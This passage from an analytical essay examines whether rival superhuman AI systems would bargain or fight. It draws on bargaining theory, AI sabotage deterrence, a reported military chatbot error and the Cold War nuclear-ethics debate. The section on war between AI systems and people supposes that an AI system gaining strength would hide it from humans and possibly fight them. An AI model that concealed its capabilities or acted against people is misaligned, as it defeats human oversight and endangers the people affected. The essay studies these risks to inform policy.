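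Places that had escaped the worst damage helped the others recover. About 80 per cent of the Japanese cities in Davis and Weinstein's sample were virtually untouched. Between 1981 and 1985, the more heavily bombed half of Vietnam's provinces received 31 per cent more state investment per person than the other half. American aid helped to rebuild western Europe. Outside powers have also reversed conquests, as when a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. After a war between two AI systems, a third could help with rebuilding or reverse a conquest if it was strong enough and wanted to. There might be no such outsider if the war involved every leading system, or if the winner had become stronger than all the others combined.

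The victors of 1945 also had reasons to let the losers recover. The United States wanted trading partners and allies against the Soviet Union, and a prosperous Japan and West Germany could be both. Nazi Germany had planned to starve tens of millions of people in eastern Europe and settle their land, so the region's recovery would have looked very different if Germany had won. The historical record of recovery therefore depends partly on which side happened to win.

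An AI system might fight for limited aims, especially if it served a government that still wanted trade and allies. But a system that had defeated its last serious rival would not need allies, and with robots it would not need foreign workers or customers either. People would have to rely on it to care about them at least a little. Redwood Research's estimates suggested that a dominant system could spare them while giving up almost nothing, so even slight concern might be enough.

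The rulers who imposed harsh settlements also grew old and died. Stalin died in 1953, and his successors released large numbers of prisoners from the labour camps and withdrew Soviet troops from Austria in 1955. Mikhail Gorbachev, who allowed the communist governments of eastern Europe to fall in 1989, was 14 when the war in Europe ended. Undoing Stalin's settlement still took more than four decades. If a victorious AI system could lock in its goals, people living under its rule could not wait for a new generation of rulers to relax the settlement.

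## Would rival AI systems behave like great powers?

If capable rivals hardly ever go to war, it matters less what a victor could lock in. Some people expect superhuman AI systems to keep the peace for the same reasons great powers usually do. No authority stands above the great powers to protect them or enforce their agreements. None of them can be sure what the others intend, and losing a war could destroy any of them. Most therefore arm, bargain and avoid fighting one another directly. On this view, their caution comes from their situation, so AI systems in the same situation should be cautious too. Even a system that cared only about its own goals would want to keep the means of pursuing them. If this is right, firmness carries little risk and step 2 of the argument is weak.

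The great powers still fought in 1914 and 1939. Whether AI systems would do better depends on why cautious actors sometimes go to war.

### Why a bargain usually exists

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to a risky war in which both take losses. The arithmetic is the same as in Powell's territorial dispute. If two systems dispute resources worth 100, and each has a 0.5 probability of winning a war but would lose 10 from the fighting whether it won or not, then war is worth 40 to each. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives the first system between 40 and 60.

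The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from war. If each side lost 40 by fighting instead of 10, war would be worth only 10 to each, and both would prefer any share between 10 and 90 to fighting. This is the best argument for the rivalry view, because a war between superhuman systems would presumably be very destructive, so both sides would accept a wide range of settlements to avoid it.

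The result assumes that the two sides roughly agree on the odds, that neither likes risk for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize. Even when a good settlement exists, the two sides still have to reach it and keep to it. Fearon thought that essentially two things could stop rational states from doing so: private information that they have reasons to misrepresent, and an inability to commit to a deal.

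### Private information

Suppose the first system can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and does not know how well its rival could withstand a war. A robust rival would lose 10 by fighting and will refuse anything below 40. A fragile one would lose 30 and will accept 20. Offering 40 avoids war and leaves the first system with 60. Offering 20 leaves it with 80 if the rival is fragile, but starts a war if the rival is robust. If the first system thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival is fragile, the low offer is worth 64 on average, so it makes that offer despite the 40 per cent chance of war.

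The rival cannot prevent this by announcing that it is robust, because a fragile rival would make the same announcement. Evidence might be more convincing, but it can be dangerous to reveal. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were confident of winning, while the Japanese thought their own chances were about even. Japan could not have corrected the Russians without revealing the plans that gave it those chances.

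The first system is more careful when war would do it more damage. If the damage would be 10, it makes the low offer when it is more than 50 per cent sure that the rival is fragile. That threshold rises to 71 per cent for damage of 40 and 83 per cent for damage of 90. The rivalry view is therefore right that ruinous wars should be rarer. But a system that was 85 per cent sure would still make the low offer and run a 15 per cent risk of a war that did it damage equal to nine tenths of the value of the prize.

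### Promises nobody can rely on

War can also break out between rivals that know everything about each other. Suppose two AI systems are competing for resources worth 100, and a war would set each back by 10. The odds are even today, but the second system is improving so fast that it would soon win 90 per cent of the time. War would then be worth 80 to it, so the first system could get no more than 20 in any later settlement. The first does better by fighting now, which is worth 40 to it. The second would gladly promise the first a permanent 45 to avoid a war, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

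If nearly all the value of the prize lies in the future, the weakening side will fight whenever it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of the prize. In this example, the chance falls by 40 percentage points and the losses are 20 per cent of the prize. Some German leaders reasoned this way in 1914, when they expected Russia's rearmament to put victory out of reach within a few years.

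For AI, the most important part of this condition is how fast power shifts. Great powers usually rise over decades, so the shift in any one year is small compared with the damage a war would do. If an AI system could go from parity to near-certain victory in a few months, its rival would prefer to attack unless a war would destroy more than half the value of the prize. Supporters of the rivalry view must therefore assume either slow progress or extremely destructive wars.

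An advantage to whoever attacks first can also prevent peace. If the attacker would win 75 per cent of the time, striking first is worth 65 to each side after losses of 10 from the fighting, and they cannot divide 100 so that both get 65. With these losses, peace is possible only if the first attacker's chance of winning is 60 per cent or lower.

Some prizes cannot be divided. Clifton gives the example of two countries that both claim a holy site. They could award it by lottery, but the loser could still fight, so the lottery would depend on another promise that nobody can enforce. Money or concessions elsewhere can often make up for losing an indivisible prize, which is one reason Fearon gave indivisibility less weight as a cause of war. Rival AI systems might find compensation harder to arrange if the prize were control over everything else, such as the authority to decide which systems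 could exist.

### What superhuman systems could do differently

AI systems might have ways round these problems that governments lack. Clifton suggests that an AI system could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood what commitments it had made. The two systems could also carry out a "value handshake", in which they build a joint successor whose goal is to follow their treaty. Like the treaty-enforcing AI that MacAskill describes, a successor that controlled both sides' forces would remove the problem of broken promises.

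In favourable cases, being able to prove their strength is enough to lead all systems to do so. Suppose a system may have a 70, 50 or 30 per cent chance of winning a war, and its rival thinks these equally likely. If the system stays silent, the rival will assume the average, 50 per cent, so a system with a 70 per cent chance gains by proving it. The rival will then assume an average of 40 per cent for any system that stays silent, so a system with a 50 per cent chance also proves its strength. Only a system with a 30 per cent chance has any reason to stay silent, and the rival can therefore infer its strength from its silence.

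This fails when the proof itself would do harm, as it would have for Japan in 1904. Clifton describes a remedy in which a system reveals its strength and its secret weapon only after the other side has committed not to exploit what it learns. The two then settle the dispute with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning it would have had in a war. Alternatively, copies of the two systems could examine each other in private and report only what the originals need to reach a bargain. In the formal version, systems that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient settlement available.

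Allan Dafoe calls the most optimistic version of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that as AI systems become more capable, they will become good enough at cooperating to solve problems that people have failed to solve. If this is true, the systems most able to fight a ruinous war would also be the least likely to start one.

### Where the remedies might fail

Clifton gives three reasons for doubt, two of which concern the early years of advanced AI. Designing a more transparent successor could be slow and difficult, and a system that stopped to do it might fall fatally behind a competitor that did not. Early systems might also become able to start a destructive war well before they could inspect one another or redesign themselves. In that case they would be little better than people at solving these problems.

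The other reason would apply even to mature systems. A very complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations of what that civilisation would do. Checking that the information is genuine may be just as hard. A rival could hand over an honest copy for inspection while a different program controlled its weapons.

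Despite these reasons, Dafoe's hypothesis could hold for mature systems even if it fails for earlier ones. But the first war might come before the systems mature, and if its outcome were permanent, the skills of later systems would come too late. The order in which AI systems gain the abilities to fight, inspect and commit therefore matters more than how cooperative they eventually become.

Incompatible commitments would remain a problem even if every system could prove its intentions. Suppose two systems must each decide what share to insist on before knowing the other's choice. Each thinks the other has a 70 per cent chance of settling for 40 and a 30 per cent chance of insisting on 60. If a clash leaves each side with 10, insisting on 60 is worth 45 on average, while settling for 40 is worth 40. Both therefore insist on 60, and they fight. Clifton suggests that systems could reduce this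 risk with a series of fallback commitments, each of which would start a new bargaining procedure if the previous ones clashed. They would have to agree on the fallback procedure, but might find that easier than agreeing on the shares.

Developers can't assume that making an AI system slightly better at credible commitment will make war less likely, because such commitments can also encourage threats. Clifton warns that this is true even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate wars caused by distrust.

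Like spite, unforgivingness shrinks the range of settlements that are better than fighting. An unforgiving system would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but the terms it prefers. Clifton suggests that preferences favouring conflict could come from human data as well as competitive training. A system that learned its values from human choices might copy a grudge that the person who made those choices would not defend on reflection.

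Goals that require nearly all the resources are another danger. If each of two systems can use the resources only if it holds at least 90 of the 100 units, an equal split is worthless to both. War would give each an even chance of ending up with 90. A coin toss would give them the same chance without the destruction, but only if the loser would honour the result. Great powers rarely have goals like this, because their rulers usually still value half an empire highly.

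### War between AI systems and people

The bargaining model implies a gloomier outlook for conflict between AI systems and humanity. AI capabilities are difficult to measure, such a war would have no precedent, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence very differently. People might give themselves an 80 per cent chance of winning because they own the power stations, while the AI systems might give themselves 70 per cent because they had found weaknesses nobody else knew about. If the stakes were worth 100 and war would do 10 worth of damage to each side, people would expect a net gain of 70 from fighting and the AI systems 60. No division of the 100 could satisfy both unless the damage to the two sides totalled at least 50.

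Power would also shift steadily towards the AI systems as they gained computing power and better training, perhaps with sudden jumps. This would give people a reason to act while they could still win. The AI systems could not easily promise to stay weak, and people could not easily promise that a later government would leave the systems running. A system that was still weak would do best to hide its growing strength, which would worsen the disagreement about each side's odds of winning.

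Two AI systems that improved at the same pace would not face this shift in power between themselves. They could therefore be at peace with each other and still go to war with people, so evidence that AI systems bargain well with one another would not be enough to reassure people. The model treats humanity as a single actor, but in practice some governments and companies would probably side with the AI systems that served them.

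### Threats to sabotage AI projects

The most developed attempt to apply great-power deterrence to AI concerns states racing to build superhuman systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a government would see a rival's bid for superhuman AI as a threat to its survival, because the rival might succeed and dominate everyone, or lose control of what it had built. Governments would therefore sabotage such a project before it finished. They could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the AI powers' position fairly well.

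The analogy is loose because nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while the threat of sabotage is meant to stop an AI project before it succeeds. A threat to wreck a data centre is also much easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country and be destroyed in return. In the bargaining model, if every government expects sabotage to work, nobody gains by racing, so the shift in power that makes preventive war attractive never happens. But sabotage takes few resources, so governments would be willing to use it on weaker evidence.

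Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects that governments may not be able to see what their rivals are doing. A missile silo shows up in satellite photographs, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' files. Governments could miss a breakthrough or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one.

Such mistakes could lead governments to attack on weak evidence. Suppose a rival has a dangerous project in 5 per cent of years. Intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of these projects, but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. About two thirds of all alarms are then false. If missing a dangerous project would do a government 100 units of harm and sabotaging its rival would do it 10, ignoring an alarm does 32 on average, so the government should attack even though the alarm is probably false.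 If it is false, the rival will see an unprovoked attack and may retaliate. In the spiral model, this kind of misreading drives conflict.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect visibility. The leading projects employ many people and use enormous numbers of chips, so foreign intelligence services have many opportunities to spy on them. Governments could also focus on a recognisable red line, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, and tell each other in advance how they would respond to a breach. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the alternatives to deterrence worse.

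Their reply is fairly convincing as long as the most capable systems need very large data centres. It weakens as the computing power needed for a given ability falls, because a government would then have to watch many more sites and have less time to act. Also, a clear red line would reduce false alarms only if outsiders could tell from a distance who was doing the research inside a building.

### What does an AI system have to lose?

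Threats between governments work partly because leaders care about their cities, their people and their own lives. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubted in September 2026 that an AI system has anything comparable for a rival to threaten. A system might not care about being switched off, and one with many backups could lose a data centre without serious harm.

The doubt is strongest for threats of punishment. A system with goals still needs computing power, energy and time to achieve them, and a rival can threaten to take those away even if the system feels no fear. But the rival would have to carry out the threat thoroughly, which would be hard against a system with many hidden copies.

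An AI system's goals also determine how vulnerable it is. If a system valued human lives, a rival could threaten billions of people, whereas a system that valued only the distant future might have almost nothing on Earth to threaten. In a conflict between the two, the first would have far more to lose and would be much easier to coerce. Great powers differ less in this respect, because their governments all want to keep their populations alive.

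### A false alarm about a Chinese ship

People who fear a hair trigger worry that bad intelligence can start military action before anybody checks it. In September 2026, CNN reported a case that came close. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began to plan an interception.

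The warning came from a chatbot's mistake, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to write up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the error look like ordinary, checked intelligence. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying evidence and halted the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

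CNN relied on four anonymous sources. One said the report "almost started a war", a personal judgement that may be too strong. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. Three senior Democratic senators then asked for inspectors general to investigate this and another reported failure. The other was a strike on Minab in Iran for which an AI targeting platform had allegedly used outdated geographical data. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

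If the account is accurate, one unchecked answer from a chatbot was enough to get aircraft launched against another nuclear power's ship. Governments that watched each other's AI projects would rely on similar mixtures of intercepts and public information, and would probably use AI to interpret them. Schuler also reports that the military and the intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI output. A government planning to sabotage foreign data centres based on intelligence interpreted by AI would need such a standard.

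The case is weaker evidence that AI has made such errors more common. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was held up for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. No chatbot was involved, and the dispute angered China but did not lead to fighting. Boarding the ship in the 2026 case might have ended the same way, although the war with Iran made the setting more dangerous.

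The incident reveals very little about how AI systems would behave as rivals. The chatbot had no goals at stake and was not bargaining with a Chinese counterpart. People decided both to launch the aircraft and to call them off. No superhuman system took part, and a more capable one might have read the manifest correctly. Officials also had time to recheck the intelligence before anyone boarded, which they might not have if AI systems controlled the forces on both sides and responded within seconds.

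## What did the debate over nuclear war conclude about irreversible risks?

Since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, rival governments have faced the possibility of a war whose damage nobody could undo. Western philosophers argued for decades about whether this was a reason to make concessions. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons might lower the risk of a war that could end humanity, but it would also risk Soviet domination. People at the time summarized the question as whether it was better to be red or dead.

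Philosophers debating nuclear war never agreed on how to weigh irreversible risks, but they worked out fairly precisely what each answer has to assume. The argument for accommodation between AI systems has the same structure as the nuclear argument.

### Russell and Hook

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, began a public dispute with the American philosopher Sidney Hook in 1958. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalls that Hook thought Russian rule over the world would be worse than the end of the human race. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, and that it may be immensely better than the past as long as people survive. As an example, he said that only a generation separated the Mongol ruler Genghis Khan, whom he thought horrible, from Kublai Khan, whom he thought admirable.

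Russell (1961) argued in *Has Man a Future?* that even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies believed, later generations could improve it, as people had eventually reformed or overthrown past tyrannies. "While men continue to exist, improvement is possible", he wrote. He thought the same argument should persuade Communists who dreaded a Western victory.

Russell also doubted that a nuclear war could preserve liberty, because any survivors would probably live among armed bands or under a despotism that rationed everything. He added that the war would kill people in neutral countries such as India, and that no government had a right to do this to preserve its own way of life.

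Russell admitted that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples to the two khans, and that his appeal to hope was not a logical argument. But his argument did not require tyrannies to soften quickly. If humanity has a very long future, a tyranny that ends after several centuries takes up only a small part of it.

In *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in the magazine Partisan Review, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that war and surrender were the only alternatives. He thought the balance of terror might last until both sides disarmed under controls. The critic Irving Howe also looked for a middle course. He rejected an all-out crusade against Communism because it might lead to nuclear war, and complained that supporters of unilateral disarmament barely considered how it would affect the balance of power.

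Hook also replied that domination might be permanent. A dictatorship with the world's only nuclear weapons could order any community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. People who had disarmed because they could not survive a nuclear war would have the same reason to obey that order and every later one. Hook imagined them urging the fighters to give themselves up to save the women and children. Resistance movements in the Second World War had also received weapons from countries Hitler had not conquered, but under a worldwide dictatorship there would be no such countries.

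The two men also disagreed about the rival's motives. Russell thought each side sought safety by building more weapons, which frightened the other into doing the same, as in the spiral model. Hook thought the Communists expected to triumph without a war and would start one only if they were sure of an easy victory, so he predicted no all-out war as long as the free world stayed strong. His view is close to the deterrence model, and someone who accepted it could oppose disarmament while agreeing with Russell that extinction was the worst possible outcome.

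They also valued survival differently. *Quick and the Dead*, a magazine comment on another dispute, between Russell and a critic named Kristol, quotes the question of whether "no world should be preferable to some worlds". It favors Russell's side if one must choose. But people who give overriding weight to extreme suffering might answer yes, and they would not consider extinction the worst outcome just because it is permanent.

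### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked how to choose between a smaller risk of a greater disaster and a larger risk of a lesser one. Like Russell, he considered nuclear war a greater disaster than Soviet domination, but he concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible.

Kavka thought that neither of two familiar rules suited the choice. One is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and choosing the policy with the highest total. Nobody had the numbers to do this. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* reports that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war still rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, similarly objects that percentages for AI catastrophe express how confident someone feels, because there are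 no past cases from which to calculate them.

The other rule, maximin, is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it also makes no use of them when people know something about them. Someone who followed it strictly would accept near-certain domination to remove a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear war.

Kavka proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle instead. Under this principle, people who can rank the disasters and their probabilities, but cannot put reliable numbers on them, should choose the policy least likely to lead to any disaster. Kavka judged that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after unilateral disarmament, so the principle supported deterrence.

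In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), McMahan found a gap in this reasoning. Either policy could lead to either disaster, so Kavka had compared only two of the four probabilities that matter. Some invented numbers illustrate the problem, assuming at most one disaster happens.

| Policy | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of domination | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 4% | 14% |
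| Unilateral disarmament | 1% | 12% | 13% |

Here, as Kavka assumed, war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, but disarmament still has the lower chance of disaster. To guarantee his conclusion, Kavka also needed war after disarmament to be at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubted this. Even the strongest supporters of deterrence had warned that small weaknesses in the American position might let the Soviet Union force the United States to surrender.

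The principle, as McMahan quotes it, also does not distinguish between disasters by how bad they are, so fifty years of foreign rule and the end of humanity would count equally if both qualified as disasters.

### Threats that nobody should carry out

Kavka also saw a difficulty for anyone who relies on threats of irreversible harm. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he imagines a country that a surprise attack has just destroyed. Retaliation could no longer save the country and would kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout and dust might destroy the human race. Retaliating would therefore be wrong. But if only a sincere intention to retaliate could have prevented the attack, forming that intention beforehand may have been right.

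Kavka argues that a fully rational and moral government could not form the intention to retaliate, because it would know that it would have conclusive reasons not to follow through. He compares this to an offer of a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make them very sick for a day. The money would be paid in the morning, so by the afternoon there would be no reason to drink.

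The ability to retaliate may deter a rival even if the defender doesn't intend to use it. Kavka accepted that this ability was probably enough to deter the cautious governments of his day. But he wanted deterrence never to fail, even against a future leader willing to take large risks, and the Western democracies had been slow to recognise the threat from Hitler.

A superhuman AI system that valued humanity would have the same trouble threatening to destroy it, especially if its rival could inspect how it made decisions. It could more credibly threaten limited harm that it would be willing to cause. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, similarly proposes that the United States aim its nuclear weapons at an adversary's military power and senior leaders and give up threats against civilians.

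### McMahan's case for giving up nuclear weapons

McMahan reached the opposite conclusion from Kavka. His argument has four main steps. First, nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for the countries that fought, for neutral countries and for future generations. Second, if the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and defended itself by other means, the chance of nuclear war would fall. Third, the chance of Soviet domination would rise, but not by significantly more than the chance of war fell. Fourth, a policy that lowers the chance of a very bad outcome is better than one that does not, unless it raises the chance of a less bad outcome by significantly more or has other serious drawbacks.

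McMahan argued that American disarmament would make war less likely. The Soviet Union would have no American missiles to destroy in a first strike, and a Soviet launch by mistake would not set off American retaliation. He acknowledged that Moscow might use nuclear threats to force a surrender, but he thought such threats would drive the United States to rearm and frighten other countries into building arsenals. Even if the threats worked, the Soviet Union would have to govern a huge and hostile population.

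He defined nuclear war as the extensive use of nuclear weapons, and counted a few coercive strikes among the harms of domination. This definition makes it easier to show that disarmament would prevent nuclear war, but it also makes domination a worse outcome.

The most original part of his case concerns future generations. An opponent could argue that concern for our descendants is a reason to risk war, because people born under a tyranny suffer, while people who never exist lose nothing by extinction.

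McMahan answered with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who married whom and when they had children, so after enough generations, nobody alive would have existed otherwise. If these people had lives worth living, they could not complain that domination had made them worse off. So any reason to spare the distant future from tyranny would have to be impersonal, and McMahan thought that, impersonally, it must matter more that people with worthwhile lives exist at all. He thought this was especially clear because Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever".

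He also argued that it can be good for people to come into existence. Most people think it is wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but misery, and the most natural explanation is that doing so harms that person. If so, creating someone with a good life must benefit that person, and there is some moral reason to do it.

McMahan saw that this could not be the whole explanation. Settling a second planet might double the number of future people, so failing to settle it could prevent as many lives as extinction would, yet extinction seems far worse. He explained the difference by adding that extinction would end the development of human culture and take much of the meaning from the last generation's lives.

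### Where the disagreement lies

| Writer | Worse disaster | Would domination end? | Main claim about probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Nuclear war | Yes, eventually | Accidental war becomes almost certain if the standoff lasts |
| Hook | Domination, by Russell's account | Perhaps not | All-out war will not come while the West stays strong |
| Kavka | Nuclear war | Does not affect his rule | War under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament |
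| McMahan | Nuclear war | Yes | Disarmament lowers the risk of war about as much as it raises the risk of domination |

Kavka's and McMahan's rules differ less than their conclusions do. Suppose disarmament lowers the chance of war by *x* percentage points and raises the chance of domination by *y*. Kavka's rule favours deterrence whenever *y* is greater than *x*, while McMahan's favours disarmament unless *y* is significantly greater. The rules therefore conflict only when *y* is greater than *x* but not significantly so. Otherwise, the two men disagree because they estimate *x* and *y* differently.

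How much greater *y* may be depends on the value given to future people. McMahan says that the more important it is to prevent war, the larger the added risk of domination we should accept. If disarmament lowers the chance of war by 8 percentage points and war is ten times as bad as domination, an expected-value calculation favours disarmament as long as it raises the chance of domination by less than 80 points. Under Kavka's rule, we would reject disarmament if it raised that chance by 9 points.

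This reasoning does not support disarmament if disarmament makes war more likely, and Hook thought unilateral disarmament would probably bring about what its supporters feared. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* concedes that analysts often do not know whether measures such as smaller arsenals would make things better or worse overall. As in the earlier decision model, valuing future people more then only strengthens the case for whichever policy prevents war.

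McMahan suggested that the United States could first cut its arsenal to the smallest size that would reliably deter a nuclear attack. The Soviet response would be evidence of how Moscow might respond to complete disarmament, and the United States could still retaliate if the response was hostile. Kydd recommends this kind of limited first concession in his work on reassurance.

### What the outcome of the Cold War can show

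The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having fought a nuclear war or dominated the West. Hook had been right that other outcomes were possible, although the nuclear standoff ended with one side's collapse and large arsenals remained. The West never disarmed unilaterally, so the effects of doing so are unknown.

A risk can turn out well and still not have been worth taking. Someone who plays Russian roulette once with a six-chamber revolver, for example, has about an 83 per cent chance of surviving. McMahan's argument was about the probabilities as they stood in 1986, so the peaceful ending is only indirect evidence against it.

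Near misses provide some evidence about those probabilities. Russell wrote that American radar had mistaken wild birds, and at least once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and that bombers had set off before anyone discovered the error. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

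In these cases, warning systems failed repeatedly, but people caught the failures. It is hard to say how lucky they were, because survivors would see the same record whether the risk had been high or low. If there were ten serious false alarms and each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of surviving all ten was about 60 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance.

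Decades without nuclear war are weak evidence of a low annual risk, as the earlier calculation showed. They may be weaker still if a war would have killed everyone, because no one would have been left to observe a different record. Philosophers dispute how much survivors should discount their evidence for this reason.

The discount should be small for nuclear war as most scientists understood it in the 1980s. According to McMahan, they thought extinction unlikely, so most such wars would have left survivors to record them. The historical record is less reassuring about the very worst wars, which matter most to the argument about AI.

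The Soviet collapse is also evidence about whether tyranny ends. Soviet rule became less brutal after Stalin and lasted only 74 years, much as Russell would have hoped. But richer and freer countries surrounded the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and its citizens could compare their lives with those abroad. A Soviet government that ruled the whole world would have had no such competition, so the collapse in 1991 does not refute Hook's fear of permanent domination.

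The danger of nuclear war has not ended either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an accelerating expansion of nuclear arms and growing concern about their possible use.

### When rivals' survival depends on each other

The political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, extended the nuclear debate to other threats. According to Gunitsky, who served on his dissertation committee, Sears argued that nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI have changed international politics by making each state's survival depend increasingly on what other states do, a condition he called survival interdependence. Sears proposed "existential security", the security of humanity's survival, as a goal alongside the security of states and individuals. He also argued that treating such threats as ordinary national security issues can make them worse.

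For example, suppose a new weapon lowers its owner's risk of domination by 2 percentage points and raises its rival's by the same amount. It also adds 1 point to the risk of a war that would destroy both. If each government regards domination and destruction as equally bad, building the weapon looks worthwhile to each, because it removes 2 points of risk and adds only 1. But if both build it, neither is safer from domination, and the risk of destruction rises by 2 points.

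Both governments would do better with an agreement not to build the weapon, but each would have a reason to break it. Sears's argument therefore supports mutual restraint more clearly than one-sided accommodation. If only one government gives up the weapon, it lowers the risk of a shared disaster but accepts a higher risk of domination.

### If domination would never end

Russell and McMahan were thinking of human rulers, so applying their argument to superhuman AI extends it. Both relied on the expectation that a tyranny would eventually end. That expectation would fail if a victorious AI system could preserve its goals indefinitely and control every army and police force.

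This greatly affects the argument. Suppose humanity could have a million more years, and a year under tyranny is worth half as much as a free one. Suppose also that a war has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that otherwise people recover fully and remain free. If we leave out the losses during recovery, the outcomes compare as follows.

| Outcome | Average loss, in years of free life |
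|---|---|
| Domination for 100 years | 50 |
| War with a 5% chance of extinction | 50,000 |
| Permanent domination | 500,000 |
| Certain extinction | 1,000,000 |

War is 1,000 times as bad as a century of domination, which is the comparison Russell had in mind, but permanent domination is ten times as bad as the war. Certain extinction is the worst outcome, though only twice as bad as permanent domination. If life under the tyranny was worth less than nothing, permanent domination would be worse than extinction.

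Lock-in would also undermine McMahan's reasons for thinking domination unlikely. He expected the United States to rearm if the Soviet Union threatened it, but a system that had surrendered its computing power might be unable to. He expected other countries to resist, but a strong enough victor could suppress them all. And a ruler with loyal machines would not need the cooperation of a hostile population.

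The choice would then be between two risks of permanent disaster, which suits Kavka's rule better than the choice he faced. Counting extinction and fifty years of foreign rule as equally bad seems wrong, but much less so if the foreign rule would never end. Firmness could still lead to permanent rule, though, because a war between AI systems could leave a permanent ruler. Anyone using Kavka's rule would have to add the chance of losing everything through war to the chance of losing it through concessions.

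Russell's argument still applies to concessions that a system could later reverse, such as giving up a share of its income for ten years. Hook's objection would apply if the system gave up its only means of resisting further demands, because its rival could then make the loss permanent.

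## Does accommodation prevent conflict or invite coercion?

Hook feared that people who gave in once because they dreaded a nuclear war would have to give in every time. Their rival would know this too. If everyone knows that a system yields whenever a catastrophe is at stake, anyone who wants something from it has a reason to threaten one. Accommodation may therefore make each dispute less likely to end in war but increase the number of disputes. Step 3 of the argument depends on which effect is larger.

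### What a policy of paying attracts

Suppose a rival demands 10 units of resources from a system and threatens to destroy 100 if it refuses. The system thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival would carry out the threat. On average, the system would lose 30 units by refusing, so it would lose less by handing over the 10.

Suppose twenty rivals could make the same threat. If the system always gives in, all of them have a reason to make it. Threats gain nothing against a system that always refuses, so perhaps only two rivals would make them, out of spite or because they doubt the policy.

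| Policy | Average loss per threat | Threats it attracts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Always refuse | 30 | 2 | 60 |

If each rival threatens to destroy 10,000 instead, refusing two threats loses 6,000 on average, while giving 10 to each of the twenty rivals still loses only 200. Giving in now seems better for the system, but its rivals can make the same calculation and demand more, and the more the system fears a catastrophe, the more they can demand. In a single encounter the system would rather give up anything up to 3,000 than refuse, and twenty demands close to that would total almost 60,000.

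A policy of refusing to give in to threats protects a system only from rivals that know about the policy and make threats to gain concessions. The policy is also hard to keep, because once a rival has made a threat, giving in still does the system less harm than refusing.

Forethought points out in its *Better Futures* essays that extortion could do great harm even if nobody ever carried out a threat. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they would hand over resources to extorters without extorting any themselves, and could lose most of what they have. Laws against blackmail offer some protection today, but the threshold for what counts as blackmail is high. Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if this distresses her. Forethought suspects that it may be very difficult to draw an objective line between threats and ordinary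 bargaining, and is unsure whether groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats.

### Backing down and credibility

The usual evidence against appeasement is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. His troops occupied Prague less than six months later. In Jervis's account, British leaders had mistaken an expansionist rival for one with limited grievances.

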